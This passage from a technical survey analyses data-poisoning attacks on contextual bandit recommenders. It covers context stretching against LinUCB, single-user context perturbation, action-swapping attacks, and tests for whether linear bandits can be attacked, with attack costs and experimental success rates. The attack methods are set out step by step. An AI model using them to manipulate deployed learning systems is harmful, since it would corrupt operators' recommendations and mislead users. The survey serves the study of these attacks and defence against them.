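A conference reviewer of Garcelon and colleagues' paper asked why changing contexts is fundamentally different from changing rewards, given that rewards are linear in the context. The effect on the estimate is hardly different, since reporting a quarter of the reward for the original context would produce nearly the same coefficients. The attacks differ mainly in timing, because a reward attacker sees the chosen arm before acting and so never alters the target arm's data by mistake. A context attacker has to predict the choice, and a wrong prediction can damage the estimate of the arm it wants to promote.

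### What the attacker must know, and how long contexts may be

The attacker must know much more than Contextual ACE requires. It must know that the learner is LinUCB and have access to the learner's internal estimates, or to enough of the learner's history and settings to reconstruct them. It must also know ν, a positive lower bound on the best target arm's reward in any context.

Garcelon and colleagues argue that ν is easy to obtain in advertising, because a company can estimate it from its earlier campaigns and can choose which of its advertisements to promote. But the limit has to hold for every user. If the attacker assumes ν = 0.5 but the target yields a reward of only 0.15 for some group of users, a rival that yields 0.8 for them still appears to yield 0.2 after the attack, so LinUCB keeps choosing it. A larger target set makes the condition easier to meet, because only one target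 arm has to yield at least ν in each context.

LinUCB also assumes that no context is longer than L, and the proof holds only if stretched contexts stay within that limit. The theorem therefore requires every genuine context to have length at most νL/2, which is a quarter of the permitted length when ν = 0.5. A context this short can produce a reward of ν only if the target's parameter vector has length at least 2/L. So the theorem can't apply to the two-article site of the previous section, where L and the limit S on the length of the parameter vectors were both 1.

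When genuine contexts are longer, the attacker can limit the stretching factor to min(2/ν, L/‖x‖), which keeps the altered context's length within L. Garcelon and colleagues have no general bound on the attack cost of this version. They acknowledge that the limit doesn't help the attacker, but warn that an attack without it would be easy to detect and might succeed only by breaking an assumption the learner makes. If a system scales all its contexts to length L, the permitted factor is 1, so the attack changes nothing. Another reviewer pointed out that the attack is also detectable under the theorem's condition, because genuine contexts are then all short and altered ones are longer.

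Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − Kδ, LinUCB chooses rivals at most

32K² · [λ/α² + σ²d log((λd + TL²α²)/(dλδ))]³

times in T rounds, with α = 2/ν. The bound on the total length of the changes is 2/ν times as large. Both grow as the cube of log T, although the abstract again gives the cost as O(log T). The last inequality in the printed proof in fact implies a bound that grows only as the square of log T, so the cubic version is looser than it needs to be.

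Neither version helps much at realistic horizons. For ten arms, 30 features, σ = 0.1, λ = 0.1, δ = 0.01, L = 1 and ν = 0.5, the cubic bound allows about 700,000 rival choices in a million rounds. An assessor can conclude from the theorem that the attack eventually works, but needs experiments to learn how quickly.

### Why randomised learners can spoil the attack

Garcelon and colleagues ran ConicAttack in 2020 on the same synthetic, Jester and MovieLens data as their reward attacks, with 20 runs of a million rounds per learner. They chose 30% of the arms at random as targets and gave the attacker the exact value of ν. Some contexts were too long for the theorem to apply. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which each learner chose a target arm.

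| Learner | Synthetic, no attack | Synthetic, attacked | Jester, no attack | Jester, attacked | MovieLens, no attack | MovieLens, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 28.91% | 98.55% | 26.59% | 98.36% | 31.13% | 99.61% |
| ε-greedy | 25.7% | 89.71% | 25.85% | 99.85% | 31.78% | 99.92% |
| LinTS | 27.2% | 30.93% | 26.10% | 97.26% | 33.24% | 98.82% |

The attack worked against LinUCB on all three datasets. It had almost no effect on LinTS on the synthetic data but worked against it on the other two.

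The proof doesn't cover LinTS or ε-greedy, because an attacker can't be sure what a randomised learner will choose. Garcelon and colleagues suspect that this uncertainty caused the problem on the synthetic data. If the attacker expects the learner to choose a rival and stretches the context, but the learner chooses the target, the stretched record enters the target's regression and shrinks the target's estimate.

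A few such mistakes can do a lot of harm, because long contexts weigh heavily in least squares. Take a single feature that always equals 1, a target worth 0.5, a rival worth 0.8 and α = 4. Say that 25 of the target's 125 records come from stretched rounds. Ignoring the penalty and the noise, the target's estimate is

(100 × 0.5 + 25 × 4 × 0.5) / (100 + 25 × 16) = 0.2,

which is also what the stretched rival looks worth. So the attack loses its effect once a fifth of the target's records are of this kind. If the target is worth only 0.1, the attacker has to use α = 20, and about one such record in 230 is enough to cancel the advantage. A low ν on the synthetic data could therefore explain why LinTS held out there and nowhere else, but that is a guess.

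The attack's success against ε-greedy surprised Garcelon and colleagues. One likely reason is that their ε-greedy explores with probability 1/√t in round t, or only about 2,000 random choices in a million rounds. In every other round, the attacker can compute the learner's choice, and stretching the context doesn't change it.

On the synthetic data, the attack cost for LinTS grew in proportion to T, so the attack failed by the usual definition. But the learner's regret also grew in proportion to T, which means the attacker ruined its recommendations without gaining control of them. On both real datasets, LinTS chose target arms more than 97% of the time, so randomised choice is poor protection for an assessor to rely on.

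### Altering the context of a single user

An attacker who can rewrite every user's context may be rare, because authentication and encryption usually protect the channel between users and a large system. Garcelon and colleagues also consider an attacker who controls only what a single user's device sends. The attacker adds a vector y to this user's true context x†. The learner then chooses an arm for x† + y, but the reward still depends on x†. The attacker again knows all the learner's parameters.

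The attacker looks for the smallest change that makes LinUCB choose a target arm in this round:

minimise ‖y‖ subject to: best score of any rival at x† + y, plus ξ ≤ best score of any target at x† + y,

where ξ is a small positive margin. The problem is not convex, because raising a score that is itself a maximum over many possible parameters can have several separate solutions. General-purpose solvers can still attack it, but slowly and without a guarantee of finding the smallest change.

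The attacker's problem sometimes has no solution. For each arm, LinUCB keeps a confidence ellipsoid, a set of plausible parameter vectors, and scores the arm by the highest reward that any of those vectors would give. Garcelon and colleagues prove that the problem has a solution exactly when some point of a target arm's ellipsoid lies outside the convex hull of all the rival arms' ellipsoids, which is the smallest convex set that contains them.

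With one feature, the ellipsoids are intervals. Suppose LinUCB's interval for the coefficient is 0.2 to 0.4 for one rival, 0.6 to 0.8 for another and 0.45 to 0.55 for the target. The hull of the rivals' intervals runs from 0.2 to 0.8 and contains the target's whole interval. The second rival has the best score in any positive context and the first in any negative one, so the target never wins. If the target's interval reached up to 0.85, a positive context would make it win. With more features, if a point in the target's ellipsoid lies outside the hull, a flat surface can always separate that point from the hull. The direction perpendicular to the surface, toward the point, is a context in which the target has the best score.

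The theorem allows any vector of numbers as a context, including ones that describe no possible user. On the two-article site, readers of the first kind have the context (1, 0) and readers of the second kind (0, 1), and the rival gets more clicks from both. With plenty of data, the target's small ellipsoid lies outside the rival's, so the attack is possible in theory. But the target wins only if at least one entry of the context is negative. The smallest change that works, from (1, 0) to roughly (0.06, −0.24), has a length of 0.97, almost that of the original context. A check that rejects negative entries would block it. An assessor should therefore ask whether any valid context favours the target.

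If a target arm is the best for some share of users, LinUCB learns this, and without an attack the hull condition fails in at most about √T rounds. Garcelon and colleagues can't extend this result to a learner under attack, because each successful attack pairs a reward from x† with a different context in the target arm's data. The arm's confidence ellipsoid may then no longer contain the arm's true parameters.

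### Easier versions of the single-user problem

Garcelon and colleagues replace the target's score with its predicted reward alone, while the rivals keep their exploration bonus. This turns the problem into a second-order cone program, a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. They solve it for each target arm and use the smallest change. They call this a relaxation, but it is stricter than the original problem because the target must now have the highest score without its bonus. It has a solution only if the target's estimated parameter vector itself lies outside the rivals' hull.

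Against LinTS the attacker can't guarantee a choice, so it aims for a target arm with probability at least 1 − δ. Nobody has a closed formula for this probability when there are several rivals. The attacker instead requires that each rival beat the target with probability at most δ divided by the number of rivals, which makes the total chance of failure at most δ. For a rival a, this means

(x† + y)ᵀ(θ̂_target − θ̂ₐ) − ξ ≥ z · s,

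where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two randomly drawn predictions and z comes from the normal distribution. With ten arms, one target and δ = 0.05, z is about 2.54, so the target has to lead each rival by about two and a half standard deviations. This is again a second-order cone program. Attacking ε-greedy is simpler because it has no confidence intervals, and the attacker solves a quadratic program with linear constraints.

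The experiments used 100 equally common contexts and 40 runs of a million rounds. The attacker controlled one randomly chosen context, and the target was the worst arm for that context. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Learner and attack | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, no attack | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.39% |
| LinUCB, full problem | 88.30% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
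| LinUCB, relaxed problem | 13.76% | 97.81% | 4.09% |
| ε-greedy, full problem | 99.98% | 99.95% | 99.97% |
| LinTS, relaxed problem | 18.21% | 80.48% | 5.56% |

The relaxation is convenient, but on MovieLens the relaxed attack on LinUCB almost always failed, whereas the full attack almost never did. The full attack evidently relies heavily on the target's exploration bonus, since it finds contexts where LinUCB's uncertainty is high enough to make it choose the target.

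Garcelon and colleagues attribute the good results on Jester to the geometry of its arms. Only 5% of them have parameter vectors inside the convex hull of the others, compared with 8% for MovieLens and 20% for the synthetic data. This fits the synthetic results, but a three-point difference can hardly explain why the relaxed attack on LinUCB worked 97.81% of the time on Jester and 4.09% on MovieLens. The sizes of the ellipsoids probably matter too, since wide intervals for the other arms enlarge their hull.

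In the single-user attack, the total size of the context changes grew in proportion to the number of rounds, T, on every dataset. The user appeared in about 10,000 of the million rounds, and the attacker had to change the context each time. An attacker who stretches contexts has to intervene less and less, because stretching misleads the learner about the rival arms. In the single-user attack, however, the target arm remains a poor choice for x†, and its low rewards count against it in later rounds. Full attacks on LinUCB required less total change than relaxed ones, and attacks on LinTS required the most because the attacker wanted a 95% chance of success.

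So this attack never meets the usual definition of success. It lets the attacker control what one person sees, but only for as long as the attacker keeps changing that person's contexts. A reviewer of the paper by Garcelon and colleagues doubted that an attacker could do this to several users at once. The users' problems don't interfere within a round, because the attacker solves only the one for the user who has arrived, but they might over time, since all the false records enter the same regressions.

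### Context attacks since 2020

Little work on context attacks against linear learners has followed. In May 2026, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* still listed only the paper by Garcelon and colleagues under context poisoning. Newer work studies other kinds of attacker or learner.

In *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits*, Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2024) replace the outside attacker with the arms themselves. Each arm stands for a seller who describes its own product to the learner and wants to be chosen as often as possible. Rewards depend on the true description, and all arms share one parameter vector. The paper proves that when the sellers are in a Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing its strategy alone, LinUCB's regret grows in proportion to T unless choosing at random would do well anyway. Every seller exaggerates until all the products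 look equally good, so the learner has no basis for choosing among them. The same happens to RobustBandit, a learner built to tolerate altered contexts, because its guarantee holds only if the total alteration is limited, and these sellers face no limit.

The sellers need very little knowledge. In a 2024 simulation with five arms, each seller adjusted its description after every 10,000 rounds, using only how often the learner had chosen that seller. After 20 periods, LinUCB did almost as badly as random choice. But no seller gains the control that ConicAttack gives an attacker, because the other sellers exaggerate too. Kleine Buening and colleagues and *COBRA* (2025) both propose learners that make honest reporting approximately the best strategy for sellers.

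*An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) also considers an outside attacker with limited knowledge. Its attack, AdvBandit, targets learners that predict rewards with a neural network. The attacker sees the true contexts and the learner's choices, but not the rewards or the learner's internals. It trains a model to imitate the learner's recent choices and uses it to find small changes to the context that should lead the learner to choose the arm with the lowest estimated reward. A Gaussian process bandit adjusts how much weight the attacker gives to success and to staying inconspicuous. In the standard set-up, the attacker intervenes in 200 of 5,000 rounds and changes no feature by more than 0.3.

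On Yelp restaurant ratings, AdvBandit succeeded in 78.8% of its attempts against NeuralUCB and 76.6% against Neural-LinUCB, which both use upper confidence bounds. It succeeded in 66.0% against NeuralTS, which samples at random, and in 58.2% against RobustBandit and 53.4% against R-NeuralUCB, which were both built to resist false data. The exact values are unreliable, because an appendix gives rates of 57.8% for NeuralUCB and 41% for RobustBandit, and two tables give regrets of 673 and 393 for what appears to be the same experiment. Both sets of success rates are higher for NeuralUCB than for RobustBandit, and the lower rate for NeuralTS is consistent with the suspicion that random choice makes context attacks harder.

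Telikani and Gandomi also state a theorem that the learner's regret grows in proportion to the number of attacks. The guarantee counts only rounds in which the permitted change to the context is too small to close the gap between the best arm and the target. The attack would fail in those rounds against a learner with accurate estimates, so the definition seems backwards, and the support for AdvBandit comes from its experiments. Even if the theorem holds, it guarantees damage only in proportion to the number of attacks. It doesn't show that a few altered contexts can make a neural learner choose a fixed target almost always, as ConicAttack does with LinUCB.

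## Swapping the action the learner chose

An attacker who can change neither the contexts nor the rewards may still be able to change the action. In action poisoning, the attacker swaps the arm after the learner has chosen one, and the learner attributes the resulting reward to the arm it chose. *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* defines the attack cost as the number of rounds in which the attacker swaps the arm.

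Swapping actions gives an attacker less control than poisoning rewards. The attacker can't report an arbitrary number and can only choose which arm's reward the learner receives, so the expected reward can't fall below the worst arm's. But because every reward is real, a range check won't find impossible values such as the −1.65 clicks in the earlier example. An assessor should ask whether each reward arrives with a trustworthy record of the arm the user saw. If it does, the learner can credit the right arm and the attack fails.

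### The attack on ordinary bandits

*Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) introduced this attack for learners without contexts. An attacker who knows the mean rewards can pull the worst arm whenever the learner picks a non-target arm. Every non-target arm then appears to have the worst arm's mean reward, so a no-regret learner settles on the target.

An attacker who doesn't know the means has to find the worst arm while the attack is running. It keeps its own average for each arm, using only rewards that the arm really produced. In the first K rounds the learner tries each arm once and the attacker does nothing. After that, whenever the learner picks a rival, the attacker carries out the arm with the lowest value of

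(attacker's average) − β(N),

where N is the number of times the system has carried out that arm and β(N) is the error bound from Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB. This is UCB in reverse: UCB tries arms that might be the best, and this rule tries arms that might be the worst. It soon settles on the arm that really is the worst, and the rivals' averages, as the learner computes them, fall towards that arm's mean.

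Liu and Lai prove that the number of swaps against UCB is of order log T and grows as the target's lead over the worst arm shrinks. In one of their simulated problems, ten arms have means from 0.1 to 1, the target's mean is 0.2 and σ is 0.1. For this problem, their bound is about 27,000 swaps in ten million rounds, or 0.3%.

### Why the target must not be the worst arm

If the target is the worst arm, no swap can make a rival look worse than the target. This rules out some attacks that are easy with reward poisoning. On the two-article site described earlier, a reward attacker could promote the less popular article by deleting about 140 clicks. An action attacker can't do this with few swaps, because the less popular of two articles is also the worst. The attacker would need a third article that even fewer readers of each kind click on.

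Liu and Lai prove that no attack with logarithmic cost can make UCB choose the worst of K arms in more than T − O(T^a) rounds, where a can be any number below 9/(64K). This limit is weak. With ten arms, a is below 0.015, so T^a is less than 1.3 even when T is ten million. An attack that forced the worst arm in T − O(T^a) rounds would also still count as successful by the usual definition.

An attacker willing to make more than a logarithmic number of swaps can promote the worst arm by making it look slightly better. Suppose the target's click rate is 0.2 and its only rival's is 0.8. The attacker replaces every choice of the rival with the target, so the rival's click rate also appears to be 0.2. It also replaces 8.5% of the target choices with the rival, which raises the target's apparent click rate to 0.251. By Slivkins's bound, UCB1 then picks the rival at most about 42,000 times in a million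 rounds. Adding about 85,000 swaps of the target brings the total to about 127,000. Over longer horizons, the attacker can improve the target by less, and the total then grows roughly as T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. This growth is sublinear, so the attack succeeds by the usual definition, but it alters about one in eight of the first million rounds.

In a contextual bandit, the worst arm can differ between users. The theory for linear learners therefore requires the target to beat the worst arm in every context, though it doesn't have to be the best arm in any. In *Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023), the published version of the 2021 paper, Liu and Lai argue that without this condition there are sequences of contexts on which no efficient attack on LinUCB can succeed. They assume the attacker wants to give the target a fixed advantage, so their argument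 doesn't rule out the slower method just described.

In another experiment, the target was the worst arm for some users, who made up between 0.1% and 50% of contexts. The number of swaps grew roughly in proportion to that share. In practice, an attacker can therefore still make the learner choose a target that is worst for only a few users.

### The white-box attack

Here "white-box" means that the attacker knows every arm's parameter vector. Each arm has its own parameters, and all expected rewards are positive. The attacker also needs a number α between 0 and ½ such that, in every context,

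(worst arm's expected reward) ≤ (1 − 2α) × (target's expected reward).

When the learner picks the target, the attacker does nothing. When the learner picks a rival, the attacker carries out the target with probability ε and the worst arm for the current context otherwise. Writing v for the target's expected reward and w for the worst arm's, the probability is

ε = ((1 − α)v − w) / (v − w).

With v = 0.5, w = 0.2 and α = 0.2, ε is (0.4 − 0.2)/0.3 = 2/3. The learner's reward then averages (2/3) × 0.5 + (1/3) × 0.2 = 0.4, which is 80% of the target's 0.5. This ratio is the same in every context, so every other action appears to have the parameter vector (1 − α)θ, where θ is the target's own vector.

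Always carrying out the worst arm would lower the rivals' apparent rewards further, to 0.2. But if different arms are worst in different contexts, those rewards would no longer be a linear function of the context, and the learner's guarantee might not hold. Mixing in the target keeps them linear. If one arm is worst in every context, the attacker can use it every time without mixing. In this example, that would triple the gap from 0.1 to 0.3, and LinUCB's bound on rival choices falls with the square of the gap.

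The condition on α keeps ε between ½ and 1 − α, so the user sees the target at least half the time even when the learner picks a rival.

By the same regret argument as for reward poisoning, the learner picks rivals at most R(T)/(αγ) times, where γ is the target's smallest expected reward in any context. Liu and Lai state this result for every no-regret learner in this model. However, random swapping adds noise. In the example, switching between 0.5 and 0.2 adds a standard deviation of about 0.14, which might exceed the noise level that a learner's guarantee assumes. The separate proof for LinUCB allows for this extra noise. The issue doesn't arise with clicks, since a mixture of two click rates is another click rate.

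### The black-box attack

In the black-box version, the attacker knows neither the parameter vectors nor the learner's algorithm. It sees the context, the chosen arm and the reward. It runs its own ridge regression for each arm and, each time the learner picks a rival, takes these steps:

1. For every arm except the target, it computes a lower confidence bound on the expected reward in the current context. The arm with the lowest bound is its candidate for the worst arm.
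2. It puts its own estimates of v and w into the formula for ε. If the result is below ½ it uses ½, and if it is above 1 − α it uses 1 − α.
3. It carries out the target with probability ε and the candidate otherwise.
4. It adds a record to the regressions of both arms. The arm that it carried out gets the reward divided by the probability of that choice, and the other arm gets zero.

The last step is importance weighting. With ε = 2/3, the target's record is 1.5 times the reward in two-thirds of these rounds and zero in the rest, so it averages 0.5, the target's true value. The candidate's record is three times the reward in one-third of the rounds and zero in the rest, so it averages 0.2. Each swap therefore gives the attacker unbiased records for both arms, and the limits on ε cap the weights at 2 for the target and 1/α for the candidate.

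The learner sees the same rewards as the attacker but attributes them to the arms it chose and does not weight them, so its estimate for each rival arm approaches (1 − α)θ. The attacker's estimates approach the true parameters, and its only advantage is knowing which arm produced each reward.

The false rewards drift as the attacker's estimates improve, as in ACE. For LinUCB, Liu and Lai bound the total effect of this drift and prove that the attack works. Garcelon and colleagues have no such proof for their adaptive reward attack. For learners other than LinUCB, the evidence for the black-box action attack is also experimental.

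Even a black-box attacker must know the noise level, the horizon and limits on the lengths of the contexts and parameter vectors, because the confidence bounds require them. The attacker must also know α or a lower bound on it, which means knowing something, before the attack begins, about how far the target leads the worst arm. Halving α to be cautious multiplies the leading term of the black-box cost bound by 16. An overestimate may do less harm. If the target is worth 0.5 and the worst arm 0.4, α = 0.2 is too large for the proof to apply, but the lower limit on ε makes the rivals appear to be worth 0.45, which is still less than the target.

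### Costs in theory and in simulation

Against LinUCB, the attacker makes at most on the order of log² T swaps if it knows the parameters and log³ T if it doesn't. The abstract describes both as logarithmic. Liu and Lai note that log² T matches Garcelon and colleagues' bound for reward poisoning, though that bound measures the total size of the changes to the rewards rather than the number of rounds attacked.

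The paper describes the black-box bound on swaps as larger than the white-box bound by a single factor of log T, but the constants matter far more. With the settings of its synthetic experiment and γ = 0.5, the white-box bound is about 19 million swaps in a run of only a million rounds. The black-box bound is roughly a million times larger, so neither is useful to an assessor at a realistic horizon.

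The experiments used ten arms, six features, α = 0.2 and ten runs of a million rounds per case. The real data came from ratings of ten jokes in Jester and ten films in MovieLens. The table shows the average number of rounds in which the learner chose the target.

| Learner and attack | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, no attack | 8,681 | 16,927 | 13,303 |
| LinUCB, white-box | 981,019 | 911,677 | 969,119 |
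| LinUCB, black-box | 916,141 | 875,285 | 887,373 |
| LinTS, no attack | 5,047 | 18,038 | 9,759 |
| LinTS, white-box | 981,113 | 908,488 | 956,821 |
| LinTS, black-box | 918,404 | 862,557 | 825,035 |
| ε-greedy, no attack | 2,125 | 5,909 | 3,274 |
| ε-greedy, white-box | 982,123 | 971,651 | 980,066 |
| ε-greedy, black-box | 973,379 | 939,090 | 935,294 |

The attacker intervenes only when the learner picks a rival, so the table also gives an upper limit on the number of swaps. For LinUCB on the synthetic data, the attacker makes at most about 19,000 swaps if it knows the parameters and 84,000 if it doesn't, which is about four times as many. The limit is highest for the black-box attack on LinTS with MovieLens data, where the learner still picked rivals in more than one round in six.

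Random choice gave LinTS no special protection, because an action attacker, unlike one using ConicAttack, doesn't have to predict what the learner will choose.

Liu and Lai also ran the attacks with rewards between −1 and 1. The attacker added 3 to every reward in its own calculations to make them positive, and the attacks still worked. These experiments fall well outside the theorem's assumptions, because with the shift and α = 0.2, the condition on α can't hold in any context where the target's true expected reward is below 1/3. The method therefore seems to work even in some cases the theorem doesn't cover.

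### Other learners

The published version extends the attack to generalized linear models, which pass the linear prediction through a fixed curve and so can represent click probabilities. Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, had already applied action swapping to learners whose actions affect the situations they meet next. Their attack makes one such learner, UCB-H, follow a policy the attacker chooses, and the number of swaps grows only logarithmically. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this to continuous states and actions. The attacker searches a tree of possible replacement actions and aims for a region of actions, since no learner would hit a single point exactly. The number of swaps is bounded by the learner's regret plus a sublinear term for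 the search. In ranking, the attacker instead replaces items in the list that the user sees.

All the results for linear contextual learners assume that each arm has its own parameters. Liu and Lai leave the case where arms share parameters as an open problem, and warn that some targets may be impossible to achieve in that case, as with reward poisoning.

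## Testing whether an attack is possible when arms share parameters

In the linear model, all arms share a parameter vector θ, and the expected reward of arm a is xₐᵀθ, where xₐ is the arm's fixed feature vector. As the first section noted, an attacker who poisons rewards cannot reach some targets while keeping the total size of the changes sublinear in the number of rounds. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, by Wang and colleagues, gives a calculation that identifies exactly which targets these are.

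### Why two rivals can protect each other

The example has two features and three arms. The true parameter is (1, 1) and the target is the first arm. The table shows each arm's expected reward under the true parameter and under three false ones that an attacker might try to imitate.

| Arm | Features | True: (1, 1) | False: (−2, 1) | False: (0, −0.1) | False: (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (target) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0 |
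| Second | (1, 2) | 3 | 0 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Third | (−1, 2) | 1 | 4 | −0.2 | 1 |

As in other attacks that keep the total change to rewards small, the attacker has to leave the target's rewards almost untouched. These rewards fix the learner's estimate of the second coefficient at 1, so the attacker can influence only the first. Every low reward the attacker reports for the second arm lowers the estimate of the first coefficient, which raises the predicted reward for the third arm. To push the second arm's predicted reward below 1, the attacker must push the first coefficient below −1, and the learner then predicts a reward above 3 for the third arm.

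No choice of the first coefficient avoids this. The two rivals' features add up to (0, 4), four times the target's, so in any linear model their expected rewards add up to four times the target's. With the target's expected reward at 1, at least one rival has an expected reward of 2 or more.

Without the third arm, the false parameter (−2, 1) would make the attack work. The target would keep its reward of 1, and the second arm would appear to have a reward of 0.

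### The quadratic program

Let x be the target's feature vector. Wang and colleagues split the true parameter into two parts,

θ = θ∥ + θ⊥, with θ∥ = (xᵀθ / ‖x‖²) · x.

The part θ∥ is parallel to the target's feature vector x and alone determines the target's expected reward. The part θ⊥ is orthogonal to x, so an attacker can replace it with any other vector z orthogonal to x without changing that reward. In the example, θ∥ is (0, 1) and θ⊥ is (1, 0), and choosing z = (−2, 0) gives the false parameter (−2, 1). Wang and colleagues call this a null-space attack because the vectors orthogonal to x form a null space.

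The attacker then looks for the z that puts the target furthest ahead:

maximise ε over ε and z, subject to
- xᵀθ∥ ≥ ε + xₐᵀ(θ∥ + z) for every rival a,
- xᵀz = 0,
- ‖θ∥ + z‖ ≤ 1.

This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. By the theorem, the environment is attackable for this target exactly when the largest gap, ε*, is positive. The true θ⊥ does not appear in the program, so the answer depends on the true parameter only through the target's expected reward.

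The last constraint reflects a convention that feature and parameter vectors have length at most 1. The example violates this convention because (1, 2) and (−2, 1) both have length √5. Dividing all features and parameters by √5 fixes this. It also divides every expected reward by 5, so the gap in the two-arm version shrinks from 1 to 0.2.

The scaling must keep both the true and the false parameter within the length limit. Suppose the limit, in the original units, is √2, the length of the true parameter. Then the first coefficient can't go below −1, the second arm's reward can't fall below 1, and the largest gap is zero even with the third arm removed. An assessor should therefore solve the program with and without the length limit, and check whether the learner enforces it.

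Without the limit, the program is linear, so linear programming duality turns it into a check on the features. The check uses every weighted average of the rivals' feature vectors that equals c times the target's vector for some number c. In any linear model, the same average of the rivals' expected rewards is c times the target's. If the target's expected reward is μ, some rival therefore has an expected reward of at least cμ, and the target's lead is at most (1 − c)μ. By duality, the smallest of these bounds equals ε*. In the example, the plain average of (1, 2) and (−1, 2) is (0, 2), which is twice the target's vector, so c = 2 and ε* = −1.

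A target with a positive expected reward therefore can't be attacked if some weighted average of its rivals' feature vectors equals its own multiplied by 1 or more. This can't happen if all feature vectors have the same length and no two are identical, because an average of different vectors of equal length is shorter than they are. Only the length limit on the parameters could then make an attack on such a target impossible. In a standard bandit, each arm has a feature of its own, so no average of the rivals' vectors points in the same direction as the target's, and every target can be attacked.

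### Why a positive gap is enough

An attacker who knows θ can attack directly with the program's solution. The attacker leaves the target arm's rewards unchanged and, whenever the learner picks another arm a, replaces the reward with xₐᵀ(θ∥ + z) plus noise at the usual level.

Everything the learner observes then fits a single linear model with fixed parameters, in which the target arm's expected reward exceeds every other arm's by at least ε*. The regret argument from the first section gives a total attack cost of order R(T)/ε*, or about √T/ε* for LinUCB. The attacker needs to know the true parameter and the noise level but not the learner's algorithm.

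### What "not attackable" promises

An environment is attackable if, for every no-regret learner, some attack of sublinear cost succeeds, though the attack may differ between learners. If even one no-regret learner can withstand all such attacks, the environment is not attackable, although attacks may still succeed against other learners.

The three-arm example shows how much this weakens the guarantee. Suppose the operator ignores the features and runs UCB1 on the three arms as if they were unrelated. UCB1 is still a no-regret learner here, but an attacker can report rewards averaging 0 for both rivals, and UCB1 will settle on the target after choosing each rival about log T times. The protection therefore exists only when the learner uses the linear model.

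The result also applies to only one target arm at a time. If the attacker in the same environment prefers the third arm, the false parameter (−1, 0) keeps that arm's reward at its true value of 1 and makes the first arm's reward appear to be 0 and the second's −1. The attack succeeds, and the learner loses 2 per round compared with the second arm, the same loss as if the attacker had promoted the first. To find out whether an attacker can ruin the recommendations at all, an assessor has to run the test for every arm the attacker might accept.

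### Why LinUCB resists when the gap is negative

Wang and colleagues use ordinary LinUCB as the learner that withstands all attacks. In the three-arm example, the target's feature vector is a quarter of the sum of its rivals' vectors. Multiplying a vector by a positive number multiplies its LinUCB score by the same number, and the score of a sum of vectors is never more than the sum of their scores. The target's score is therefore at most a quarter of the sum of its rivals' scores, and so at most half of the larger score. Whenever the target's score is positive, some rival scores at least twice as high, and LinUCB doesn't choose the target. This holds whatever rewards the attacker has reported.

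LinUCB chooses the target only if the target's score is zero or negative, so the attacker would have to make the target's reward of 1 look negative. The false parameter (0, −0.1) does this, since it makes all three arms look bad and the target least bad. But the attacker must then lower the target's reward by 1.1 in nearly every round, for a total of about 1.1·T.

The general proof is by contradiction. Suppose an attacker could make LinUCB choose the target in T − o(T) rounds with changes totalling o(T). Nearly all of LinUCB's data would then come from the target, and the attacker's changes, spread over about T records, would shift the estimate of the target's reward by a vanishing amount. The target's confidence interval would also shrink to zero. When LinUCB chooses the target in a late round, no other arm has a higher score, so no other arm's predicted reward exceeds the target's true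 reward by more than a vanishing error. LinUCB's estimate is therefore almost a solution of the program with a gap of zero, which is impossible if ε* is negative.

This argument doesn't cover cases where only the length limit keeps ε* from being positive, because plain LinUCB sets no hard limit on the length of its estimate. In the two-arm version with a limit of √2, for example, the program finds no gap, but an attacker who reports zeros for the second arm would still move LinUCB's estimate close to (−2, 1), and LinUCB would then choose the target.

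When ε* = 0, an attacker can sometimes succeed by slightly changing the target's rewards. *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, which extends the theorem to decision processes, proves impossibility for negative ε*, but for ε* = 0 it considers only attacks that leave the target's rewards unchanged. Take the same three arms with the true parameter (1, 0), which gives the target an expected reward of 0 and ε* = 0. If the attacker imitates the parameter (0, −δ), the target appears to earn −δ and each rival −2δ. Against a learner with regret of order √T, with δ = T^(−1/4), the total change to the rewards is of order T^(3/4), which is sublinear. The case is rare, since any positive expected reward for the target rules out a sublinear attack, but this protection is weak when the reward is close to zero. At an expected reward of 0.01, the attacker needs to change the target's rewards by only a little over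 0.01 per round, which is linear in T but may be feasible.

### Attacking without knowing the parameter

Of the true parameter, an attacker has to learn only the target's expected reward μ. The difficulty is that a learner left to itself seldom chooses a poor arm, so there is little data on it. Wang and colleagues solve this with an attack in two stages:

1. The attacker checks whether any parameter at all would make the target the best arm. If none does, it gives up.
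2. For T₁ rounds, it reports rewards that fit such a parameter for every arm, including the target. The learner soon settles on the target, and the attacker averages the target's genuine rewards to estimate μ.
3. It puts the estimate into the quadratic program. If the largest gap is not positive, it gives up.
4. Otherwise, it runs the null-space attack for the remaining rounds.

The check in step 1 is easier to pass than the full test. In the three-arm example, the parameter (0, −1) passes the check because it gives the target a reward of −1 and both rivals −2. The attacker therefore promotes the target for T₁ rounds before finding out that the target's true reward is about 1 and that the gap is negative. The false rewards in those rounds gain the attacker nothing lasting.

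Against LinUCB, the cost is of order T^(3/4) with T₁ = √T. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* uses the same two-stage design and gives a cost of order T₁ + √(T·T₁) + T/√T₁, leaving out factors for the size of the problem. Each term has a simple origin:

- The attacker may change every reward in stage one, which costs up to T₁.
- In stage one the learner still picks rivals about √T₁ times. The rewards reported in those rounds contradict the parameter that the attacker imitates later, so they act as corruption of total size √T₁. By the usual bound, corruption of size C can add C√T to LinUCB's regret, which here is √(T·T₁).
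- An average of T₁ rewards has an error of about 1/√T₁. In stage two, an error of this size in each of nearly T rounds adds up to T/√T₁.

A longer first stage improves the estimate but leaves more records that contradict the second stage. The last two terms are equal when T₁ = √T, where both are T^(3/4). The target's own false rewards from stage one also contradict stage two. In the version for decision processes, the attacker corrects for this gradually by making small adjustments to the target's later rewards, which total order T₁.

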